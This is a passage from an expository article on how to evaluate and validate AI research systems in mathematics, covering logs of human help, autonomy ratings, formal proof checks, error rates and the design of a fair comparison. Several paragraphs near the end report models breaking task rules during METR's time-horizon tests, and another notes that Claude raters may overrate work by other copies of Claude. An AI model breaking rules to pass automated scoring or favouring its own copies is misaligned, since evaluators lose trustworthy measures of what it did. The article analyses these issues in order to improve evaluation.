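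All of this is consistent with the main claim. Rethlas found the idea for the counterexample by itself, including an obscure result by Jensen that it depends on. "Essentially no human intervention" is a fair description of the mathematical ideas, but too strong for the project as a whole. Anyone with a library subscription could have downloaded the articles, but Archon might have failed without them, so an evaluator should record both how much expertise an intervention took and how much difference it made.

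Ju and colleagues also measured what a more substantial intervention would add. When three parts of the Lean proof were still missing, they saved Archon's state and continued from it twice, once with a person's written plan for the missing parts and once with Archon working alone.

| | Sessions | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| With the human plan | 1 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| Without it | 2 | 3 hours 43 minutes |

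Archon succeeded with and without the person's plan, but took about 70% longer without it. When it had the plan, it kept to its own approach and used only some of the plan's intermediate observations. A log would have recorded that a person supplied a proof strategy, which is true but would mislead readers into thinking that Archon followed it.

There was only one continuation of each kind, so chance could explain part of the difference. The times also exclude how long the person spent writing the plan. If writing it took more than an hour and a half, the person spent more time on the plan than it saved in computing time.

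### Transcripts, rules and interaction cards

The most complete record is a full transcript of every message, with the time, the sender and the version of the model. After its experience with the first batch, First Proof asked participants in a later informal exercise to publish complete transcripts, along with details of all human involvement and the resources they used. A transcript can still leave out important work, such as nine conversations that someone deleted before publishing the tenth, or a discussion with a colleague about a draft before typing a question. Evaluators therefore need to log all attempts, including abandoned ones, and ask people to note the time they spent reading and thinking.

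The record is easier to interpret if evaluators set a policy on human intervention before the run. The policy could allow people to restart the system after an outage and to send one standard message whenever it stops, but forbid anyone who understands the problem from seeing drafts. Evaluators then report any departure from the policy. Without one, people tend to help when they see a chance of success, so the amount of help depends on how the run is going. Google DeepMind's entry to First Proof followed such a policy during the runs, with problem statements copied word for word and a checking prompt written in advance.

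Software can record some contributions as they happen. The AI co-mathematician adds margin notes to its reports to show where claims came from, and one example credits a search method to a user's suggestion. Readers can then see the human contribution in the report, although someone still has to check that the system attributes ideas correctly.

Readers also need a summary, because few people will read hundreds of pages of transcripts. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, suggest classifying each result by the role of the AI:

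- H, primarily human: people supplied the core mathematics, and the AI's contribution was minor.
- C, collaboration: both contributed something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous: the AI supplied the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

A number from 0 to 4 then gives the mathematical significance, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. A paper on certain constants in geometry has the rating A2, which means that the AI produced the mathematics and the result is publishable, though people posed the questions and wrote the final paper. Another paper has the rating C2 because Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs.

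Separating autonomy from significance is useful because otherwise a trivial result that an AI found alone could sound more impressive than an important one it found with help. But deciding what counts as "essential" takes much judgement, and the people judging may benefit from a particular answer. Feng and colleagues point out that AI companies have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, and that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating the AI's part in their work.

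Their paper therefore also proposes *human-AI interaction cards*, which summarise who did what in order and link to the raw prompts and outputs. Here is a card for OpenAI's First Proof entry, based on the company's own description:

| People | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Gave the problems to successive versions of an internal model | The model wrote proof attempts |
| Suggested retrying some strategies from earlier attempts | Later versions of the model wrote new attempts |
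| Asked for fuller or clearer passages after expert feedback | The model revised parts of some proofs |
| Passed material between the model and ChatGPT | ChatGPT helped with verification, formatting and style |
| Chose the best of a few attempts for some problems | None |
| Published the final attempts and simulated examples of the prompts | None |

The card covers all ten problems at once because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify what kind of help each problem received. It also doesn't give the number of attempts or the experts' comments, so we can't assign a level to each proof. Problem 6 might deserve an A if the staff only asked the model to try again, or a C if their choice of strategy was essential.

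The standard card format, laid out as a conversation, can easily omit human selection, because people can choose a result without sending the system a message. Google DeepMind's card for First Proof lists the problem statements and the checking prompt as the human contributions, but the staff's choice between two solutions appears only in the text of the report. Every card should therefore include the number of problems tried, the number of attempts at each and who chose among them.

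Autonomy levels are also difficult to compare across papers, because there are several scales. "Level 4" can mean any of the following:

| Scale | Meaning of level 4 |
|---|---|
| *AutoResearch AI* | The top level, at which AI controls, carries out and validates the research |
| *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model | AI plans and carries out work towards goals that people set; choosing the goals is level 5 |
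| *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research | The top level, at which a person supplies the idea and plan and regularly corrects the course |

A single autonomy level can also hide large differences within a project. The developers of the ZGCM-1 model rated how autonomously AI did each part of their work. They put running experiments and deploying the model at level 4, but designing its architecture and learning algorithm at level 2. These are self-ratings, but they support rating each stage of research separately.

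### What AI companies measure

AI companies have started to measure how much of their research their systems do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the 4–8 hour range.

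That figure covers only successful tasks, so it isn't a success rate for work without people. If agents succeed on a share s of tasks and people intervene in a share h of the successes, the share of tasks that succeed without help is s(1 − h). With s = 60% and h = 55%, it would be 27%. The success rate with no help allowed could be higher, because some of the tasks where people helped might have succeeded anyway. If interventions never do harm, that rate would be between 27% and 60%. OpenAI would have to withhold help on a random sample of tasks to measure it. The figure also counts a task once whether someone restarted a program or supplied the central idea.

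Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and these models may have overrated work by other copies of Claude.

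Generous ratings alone don't easily explain the increase. If the rater had wrongly assigned even 5% of other work to Claude, February's figure would have been close to 5% or higher. It was under 1%, so to produce the increase, a rater that applied the same standard in both months would need to have become much less accurate by August. That could happen if newer models describe their own role more confidently in the logs, or if the rating model changed. Anthropic could check by having people, preferably from outside the company, rate a random sample from each month without seeing the model's ratings.

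Even if the ratings are accurate, what 26% means depends on whether the company counts tasks, hours or something closer to importance. If Claude leads many routine experiments and people make the few decisions that determine what to build, a share of tasks would overstate Claude's role. The uneven ratings for ZGCM-1 suggest this is a realistic possibility.

### Measuring the human share

To measure what people contribute, an evaluator can compare a person alone, a system alone and both together on similar questions. Suppose that they solve the following shares:

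| Who works on the question | Solved |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% |
| System alone | 30% |
| Both together | 80% |

The system adds 60 points to what the person can do, and the person adds 50 points to what the system can do. These gains sum to more than 80, so no single share of the result belongs to the person, for the same reason that a model has no fixed share of what it achieves in a harness. The 60 points matter to a researcher deciding whether to use the system, and the 50 matter to a company deciding whether it still needs the researcher. The combination can also do worse than the system alone, for instance if people overrule correct answers.

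Evaluators should randomly assign which questions researchers work on with the AI system and which they work on without it. If researchers choose for themselves and give the system their easiest questions, it will seem more helpful than it is. Every group should have the same deadline, time spent checking AI output should count, and graders should not know who produced the results. Each researcher can work both with and without the system, but on different questions, because solving a question once would affect a second attempt.

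In the best-known trial of this kind, run in 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced it by about 20%. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems, but the developers' misjudgement is a good reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

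*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes METR's follow-up, in which returning developers seemed to finish 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4% faster, though both estimates were also consistent with a small slowdown. Many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit. As systems improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them, so an evaluator should finalize the list of tasks before asking for volunteers.

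Neither trial had a group in which the AI worked alone, so neither can show how much the developers added. Both trials measured programming time, but a similar trial in mathematics would also need to measure the quality of the results.

Randomising individual hints takes fewer resources. Evaluators can save a run when an expert is about to intervene, then continue several copies with the expert's message and several with a neutral one, such as a request to look again at the current approach. The neutral message matters because a system may improve just from being asked to reconsider. Ju and colleagues compared one continuation of each kind, and running several would let evaluators estimate the effect of the expert's message. This method works only if evaluators can restore the system's complete state, including its memory.

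### What a hands-off score says about a collaborative system

Google DeepMind built its AI co-mathematician to work with people. It discusses the question before starting, accepts new instructions while its agents are working, and asks for help when they get stuck. Its developers argue that such systems should count as "human-in-the-loop by default". To test it on FrontierMath Tier 4, they had to build a mode that skips the opening conversation, sets "solve the problem" as the only goal and accepts no further input. This mode returns one final answer and has a 48-hour limit.

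Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 (48%), a record in May 2026, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 19%. The result is good evidence that the system can solve hard problems without help. However, the system had no limit on model calls, whereas Epoch's usual harness limits tokens.

The score is a much weaker measure of how well the system supports a mathematician, because the special mode removes the features designed for that purpose. Lackenby's problem would have counted as a failure in this mode because the system had rejected its own proof, even though the rejected draft led to a solution in ordinary use.

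The developers' case studies have the opposite bias. They describe successes, and the developers acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. Lackenby thought the system worked best for people familiar with the area, and Bérczi expected mathematicians to differ greatly in how well they use such tools. A fair test would need many users with different levels of experience, including people who had no part in developing the system.

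It could also vary how much help each system receives. Here are two imaginary systems:

| Expert time per problem | System X solves | System Y solves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 75% |

A hands-off test would rank X first, but a mathematician with half an hour would do better with Y. The hands-off score is still worth reporting because it shows what each system can do when no expert is available.

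Counting solved problems can also miss the time a system saves by helping researchers recognise dead ends. Semon Rezchikov, who also used the AI co-mathematician, said that it helped him recognise a dead end on which he could easily have spent a week. His estimate may be wrong, as were the estimates of time saved by developers in METR's study. A trial could test for this benefit by including some questions that the suggested method cannot solve and measuring how long researchers take to abandon that method with and without the system.

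## How should a claimed result be validated?

The expert who spent two days on the graph proof could report that it was valid, but this would answer only one of the questions that matter about it. A validator has five to consider:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Does it answer the question asked?
3. Is it new?
4. Does it credit the work it builds on?
5. Does it matter?

A result can do well on correctness but poorly on importance. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomial maps. Liu reports that proof-checking software confirmed it within a day, but no software could have shown which case of the conjecture matters most to experts. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, while experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case,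 which remains open.

The usual methods of validation cover different questions:

| Method | Correct? | Answers the question? | New? | Credits its sources? | Matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | Yes, if the score captures the claim | Only if the evaluator chose the right score | No | No | No |
| Formal proof | Yes, almost certainly | Only if someone checks the formal statement | No | No | No |
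| Replication | Yes, for experiments | Partly | No | No | No |
| Laboratory test | Yes, for physical claims | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Expert referees | Usually | Yes | If they know the literature | If they know the literature | Yes, as a judgement |
| AI judge | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Can search for earlier work | Can check references | Weak evidence |

### What each method can settle

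Automatic scoring is most convincing when the result is an object that anyone can test. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. In August 2026, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. The smallest has 668 rows, so a program can check it in seconds by testing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

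More often, the score is a proxy for the claim. A program may compute a model's accuracy correctly even though the test data overlap with the training data, as may have happened in the workshop paper by The AI Scientist-v2. Rerunning the code would reproduce both the accuracy and the overlap. Replicating the result with new code or new data is harder to arrange, but it can expose such a mistake. Repeating an analysis within a system has the same limit as rerunning the code. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* describes a biology system, Robin, that analyses its data eight times and takes the consensus. This protects against an error in one analysis but not against a wrong assumption shared by all eight.

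Scripps AI Enablement ranks laboratory tests as the strongest evidence. Ding and colleagues put formal proof at the top, followed by computer-run tests and physical experiments, with human judgement and AI opinion near the bottom. The two rankings suit different fields, since a theorem can be established only by proof, while showing that a drug kills cancer cells requires an experiment.

The value of a laboratory test also depends on how people choose what to test and interpret the results. Luo summarises a test of Co-Scientist, a system that generates biomedical hypotheses. Experts selected five of its candidate compounds, and three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in preliminary experiments. Without a comparison group of compounds that the same experts had chosen unaided, the result doesn't show how much Co-Scientist contributed. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic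 compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that critics later questioned how it had identified them.

Expert referees can consider all five questions, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, as the split vote on one of Aletheia's First Proof solutions showed. AI judges are fast and cheap, but their general verdicts are unreliable. One automated reviewer accepted about half the papers a conference had rejected. In tests of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, GPT-4, now an old model, could not reliably distinguish correct from flawed results when it evaluated its own work.

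An AI judge may be more useful if it looks for particular errors instead of giving a verdict, because a mathematician can quickly check a reported error but has to read the whole proof to confirm that it has none. OSVerify, a proof-checking system that Liu describes, uses one agent to propose errors and another to check whether each is real. On a paper about the Manin constant, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in twelve rounds of review, while OSVerify found one and suggested a fix. Liu works on OSVerify and selected this example, so the result doesn't show how often the system misses errors or raises false alarms.

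### What an imperfect check does to the results

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 20% of them are right. A checker accepts 90% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Accepted claims | 180 | 80 | 260 |

The checker judges nine out of ten claims correctly, but only 180 of the 260 claims it accepts (69%) are right, because it was given four times as many wrong claims as right ones.

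The share of accepted claims that are right falls if the system keeps searching until the checker accepts a draft. The calculation in the section on stopping rules gave every draft the same chance of being right, so extra drafts did not change the accuracy, but real problems vary in difficulty. Suppose that the 1,000 claims are first drafts on 1,000 problems. On 400 of the problems, each draft has a 50% chance of being right. The system cannot solve the other 600, so every draft on them is wrong. Overall, 20% of first drafts are still right, as are 69% of the accepted ones.

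Suppose the system now writes new drafts for each problem until the checker accepts one. On the 400 easier problems, 90% of the accepted drafts are right, which makes 360. On each of the 600 hard problems, the checker eventually accepts a wrong draft, so only 36% of all 1,000 accepted drafts are right. Retrying has doubled the number of right results, from 180 to 360, but it has also increased the number of wrong ones eightfold, from 80 to 640.

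A system that revises a draft in response to the checker's objections removes the errors the checker can detect but may leave others. The checker might then accept many more than 10% of the wrong drafts.

A second check helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. The table shows the share of accepted results that are right after a second check with the same error rates as the first:

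| Second check | One draft per problem | Search until the internal checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 36% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes as the first | 69% | 36% |
| Makes mistakes independently of the first | 95% | 84% |

A copy of the internal checker that makes exactly the same mistakes adds nothing, because it accepts everything the first accepted. A fresh copy of the same model will usually fall between the last two rows. For outside validation, an evaluator should therefore choose people or software that had no part in the search, and not show them the internal checker's verdict. Such validation seems to be rare. Ding and colleagues examined nine research systems that feed the results of their own checks back into their work. Only one used an externally validated check, and it was built before language-model agents existed.

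A company's interests can influence all the checks it runs internally, even when there are several. In August 2026 Claude produced a result related to the Riemann hypothesis and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Anthropic had two of its own mathematicians examine how the result related to earlier work, while Claude and another employee wrote a formal proof. This division of labour was sensible because the formal proof addressed correctness and the mathematicians could address novelty. However, the formal proof was the only check that outsiders could verify without relying on the company's judgement.

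### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest case of formal checking so far came three months later. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. If true, it would give precise limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He published a four-page note and a library of about 17 million lines in Lean. A library of this size can go wrong in several ways, and mathematicians and programmers checked for each:

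| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Lean compiled all 175,187 files without an error |
| Lean's own checker has a bug | Separately written checkers also accepted the proof |
| The theorem isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Two comparison tools matched it to the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
| The proof assumes something unproved | The main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms |
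| The files contain code that interferes with the checking | Checkers worked from an export of the proof that contained no code to run |

Lean's *kernel* is the small part that checks each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Two of the checkers used here, con-leche and con-ron, also have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

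Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. A third went through all 175,187 files, five of which reached a limit on computing steps but passed when he raised it. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which could have exposed a mistake in the formal definition.

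The statement was easier to check because its formal version already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), users had also discussed how to specify a target theorem so that anyone could check whether a person or an AI had proved it. One recalled that when someone proposed automatically accepting verified proofs, other users immediately found ways to cheat.

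On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" (quoted in Mint, 2026). The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, endorsed the statement. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Lean's standard kernel was still rechecking the full export on November 22, but the completed checks had found no errors.

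Four days after the joint statement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Sutherland checked the shorter proof, with favourable results. Shortening the proof also made it easier to check. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the original takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud computer, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine.

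A conventional proof announced on the same day shows how much time formal checking can save. Alessandro Masullo wrote the draft of about 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before the announcement. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people, using AI, have since identified potential problems in it. Readers may need months more to determine whether he can fix them.

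Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks on Alpöge's result, so the case for trusting it does not depend on trusting Anthropic, whose shares began trading in the week of the announcement. The checks cover the classical hypothesis and its generalisation to a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function for which mathematicians have made a similar conjecture.

### What the Riemann proof leaves open

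The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes mathematical proofs as providing both certainty and understanding. Until recently the two usually came together, because people had to follow a proof to check it. The Lean checks provide only certainty. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was excited by the result but noted that nobody yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge himself wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

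The original library offers readers little help. Only one of its files contains comments, according to ITHome, and the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the mathematical tools it needs. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the shorter versions, and no mathematician had read them in full when they appeared.

People have begun to write explanations of the formal proof. Rubinstein's account, prepared with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, reached 265 pages in its second version but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, written with substantial AI help. No independent person had fully reviewed either by the beginning of December. These explanations need their own validation because, although Lean has checked the formal proof,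 an English explanation of it could still be wrong.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof may be correct despite the delay, because the institute requires more than a certificate of correctness.

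The checks also can't show how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. If this account is accurate, both contributions were essential, and the result would count as a collaboration on the scale by Feng, Trinh and colleagues. However, Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and Lean can't verify his account. The full transcripts would provide better evidence, and several new runs without his steering would help show whether Claude needed it.

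Credit to earlier mathematicians raises a similar difficulty. A Lean file records which lemmas a proof uses but not who first had the ideas behind them. After OpenAI released its ten results in August, all with Lean certificates, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. To settle such a dispute, evaluators would need to know what the model had seen, in training or during the run, and when.

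### Formal proofs with a part missing

Other recent results in Lean are less secure than the Riemann proof because one of the checks is incomplete.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a force acts on the fluid. The Lean certificate had about 230,000 lines. Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement faithfully expresses the informal one. If it doesn't, the certificate proves a different claim, and checking it with more independent kernels would not detect the mismatch. Credit was also disputed. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress with Alpöge hours before the announcement, based on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun.

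On the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without an outside force, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. Outsiders could not check the whole argument because it depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released.

An extension of the Riemann proof by the company Axiom Math covers zeta functions of certain number systems. It openly relies on three axioms besides the standard ones, each meant to represent a published theorem. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed that the proof adds only these three. Someone still has to compare them with the theorems, because Lean will accept the proof even if an axiom is slightly stronger than its theorem.

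For a formal proof, a validator should report the exact statement proved, every additional assumption and anything the proof takes from outside Lean, because readers can't learn these from "Lean verified it" alone.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

An AI research system can produce results faster than people can check them. According to Liu, OpenAI's October 2026 release consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, which an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.) About half the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

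The number of attempted problems is valuable because earlier announcements of this kind left it out. If each family covered one problem and every result held up, the model would have solved about 9% of the problems. If only the verified half held up, and verified manuscripts were spread evenly over the families, the figure would be about 5%. Both figures are rough because a family may cover more than one problem.

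The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because it includes only problems that people noticed within days, and some revisions may have been minor. Finding any remaining problems will take much longer. At First Proof's ratio of 30 referees to 39 solutions, refereeing the 361 or so unverified manuscripts would take about 280 experts.

Liu also reports that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked. This suggests that errors are common, but the eleven preprints appear in a list of selected results, so they are not a representative sample. A mistake may also be anything from a wrong constant to a fatal gap.

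OpenAI or an outside group could estimate the error rate much better by checking a random sample of the unverified manuscripts. If experts read 30 and found fatal errors in three, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. That range is wide, but it would apply to the whole unverified half, whereas errors that readers happen to notice don't show how common errors are in the rest.

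### How accurate is Kosmos?

Kosmos, the research system with a structured store of findings, works in fields where formal proof is mostly unavailable. To test it, scientists read 102 statements from three of its reports and classified 81 (79.4%) as supported and 21 as refuted.

If the statements were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 71% to 86%. The real uncertainty is larger, because statements in the same report often depend on the same data and analysis. Three reports are also too few to show how much accuracy varies between reports.

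Mistakes accumulate in a report as they do over the steps of a long task. If errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on five statements has about a 32% chance of being right, and one that depends on ten has a 10% chance. A refuted statement may be a harmless detail or essential to the argument, so evaluators should report accuracy separately for main conclusions.

Accuracy also doesn't measure novelty or importance. Kosmos's collaborators estimated that one long run was equivalent to about six months of their own research time, which is some evidence of its value. But they were estimating time they had not spent, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even time they had spent. A stronger test would give researchers the same question without Kosmos and record how long they took to reach findings of similar quality.

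### The question asked, and whether the answer is new

In early 2026 Google DeepMind used Aletheia to screen 700 of Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open. Human experts then evaluated the promising answers. Jiang, Liang and colleagues report that the project addressed 13 of the problems:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Apparently new solution, found autonomously | 5 |
| Solution already in the literature | 8 |
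| Total addressed | 13 |

Liu counts four autonomous solutions instead of five. Such counts can change if someone finds an earlier solution, or if readers disagree about what makes a solution autonomous or a problem open.

Old problems with short statements often allow readings that their author did not intend. For example, a problem might ask whether every number has some property when the author obviously meant large numbers. An AI that finds an exception at 1 has disproved the statement as written but has not answered the intended question. Formal checking can't solve this, because a Lean translation may contain the same mistake. Tsoukalas and colleagues had to correct formal statements for similar reasons. Someone who knows why the problem interested Erdős needs to check whether the answer addresses the intended question. Evaluators should count valid answers to the wrong question separately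 from invalid answers.

The eight rediscoveries show that a problem can be listed as "open" simply because nobody has updated the list. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) found published solutions to ten problems that the same database had not marked as solved. At the end of October 2025, the database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Liu reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 397, which turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

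Finding an old solution can save a mathematician months of work, but it supports a claim about searching the literature rather than making new discoveries. Counting all 13 Erdős problems as new discoveries would have overstated the number of apparently new solutions by a factor of 2.6.

A search that finds no earlier version of a result does not prove that the result is new, because an earlier version may use different terminology or be in an obscure book. If several searches by people and software with different knowledge also find nothing, the result is more likely to be new. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that developers had reported a method for checking novelty for only 38% of them.

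References are easier to audit. Scripps AI Enablement describes an audit of 15 papers from each of five research systems. In the worst cases, 21% of a system's references did not exist, the reported scores could be confirmed in only 42% of its papers, and the described method matched the code in only 20%. A system called ScientistOne had no invented references among 337, but its developers also designed the audit, so an outside group should repeat it. A reference that exists may still not support the sentence citing it, and the paper may still fail to cite the right people.

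### When the grader is wrong

Validators make mistakes too. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, although the benchmark had been in use for well over a year.

Faulty problems affect strong systems most. If every fault had made the official answer wrong, a perfect system would have scored only 58%. A system that could solve 10% of the problems would have scored about 6%, a four-point loss that few people would have noticed. But some faults may have been unclear wording, and some may even have helped a system, so the size and direction of the effect on any particular score are uncertain.

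Strong systems can help find errors in the answer key. When several of them give the same answer and it differs from the official one, an expert should solve the problem again. But if evaluators review only the answers marked wrong, every correction will raise scores. They should also review a random sample of those marked right, because some of those may be wrong answers that match errors in the key.

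A result can be hard to validate because it depends on a scoring decision, even if it contains no error. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people need. In June 2026 it published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The values differed depending on how METR scored runs in which the model broke the rules. An evaluator can count such runs as failures, exclude them or count them as successes, and would normally expect the horizon to rise in that order.

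The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a larger difference than most comparisons between models would show. METR doesn't consider the figures robust. It had also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the two larger values are above that limit. Because the test has few long tasks, rescoring a few runs can change the estimate substantially.

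How to count runs that break the rules depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know how often a model completes work within the rules should count them as failures. Leaving them out is harder to justify, because a model may break the rules mainly on tasks it can't do otherwise, and the remaining tasks would then be too easy. Counting them as successes measures how often the model passes the automated scoring, which may have little to do with the task. A run that breaks the rules can still produce a correct theorem that other mathematicians can use, but the evaluator should not count the run as evidence of what the system can do under the stated conditions.

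## What would a fair evaluation of a whole system fix, vary and report?

A fair evaluation fixes its conditions before the first run, varies only what its claim is about, and reports enough for an outsider to check both. Suppose a mathematics institute wants to license one of two AI research systems, Alder and Birch, for its combinatorics group. The systems come from different companies, and each has its own model and harness. Researchers at the institute and its partner departments have proved 61 results they have not yet published, which they agree to lend for a test.

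### The claim, the tasks and the versions

The institute first writes down its claim. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template with blanks for the tools, the cost, the human supervision, the tasks, the field, the success rate and the quality of the results. The institute fills it in: "On unpublished combinatorics questions with known proofs of at most eight pages, one of these systems, given 24 hours, $200 and no human help, produces an acceptable proof more often than the other." The claim is about complete products, so each system runs in its own harness.

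Without a written claim, the institute could find no difference in correctness, notice that Birch writes better, and announce that Birch won. To prevent this, it drafts the sentence it will publish for each possible result before the test. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of AI judges, did this. One of the sentences it prepared was that the test "cannot support a population claim", for use if the test covered too few distinct items.

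The institute then draws 40 of the 61 questions at random as tasks, with at most one from any paper. If it chose the most attractive ones, the result would apply only to questions like those. Contributors also submit their proof, which a second mathematician checks, and a note on the main idea and how long it took to find. Abouzaid and colleagues asked for similar notes in First Proof's second batch, where the work had taken from several days to four or five months. The institute must keep its contributors' notes out of the systems' input because they can give away the answer.

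A fair evaluation must give both systems the same background in each question. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that supplying scientific background raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on complete problems in SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 4.6% to 12.3%.

Evaluators often try the questions on a public model first and discard the ones it solves. If that model is the one inside Alder, this removes questions that are easy for Alder but keeps those that are easy only for Birch, which biases the evaluation against Alder. First Proof's screening for the second batch, for example, included the main model of one entry, Momus, but not that of the other three. The bias was probably small, because the organisers discarded only two candidate questions at that stage. The institute avoids the problem by not screening at all.

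The institute then records each system's exact model version, reasoning effort, harness code and prompts. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) publishes such a list, which shows that GPT-6 Astra ran at maximum effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, a difference that the models' names alone would not reveal. If a company updates its model halfway through the test, the final score mixes results from two versions. The institute therefore runs both systems on all 40 questions within one week, in random order.

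### Tools, memory, budget and people

Both systems get a code interpreter, Lean and the open web. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) points out that answers can leak through training data or retrieval, and that traces of a paper may survive in forum posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks. The institute therefore excludes results that anyone has presented in public. It keeps web access on because its mathematicians will use it. The web changes from day to day, so the institute saves every page the systems open and runs both systems on a question at the same time. Otherwise one might find a paper that appeared after the other had finished.

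Each run starts with empty memory, including any memory attached to the user's account. If the institute skipped this step, the order of the questions could affect the score.

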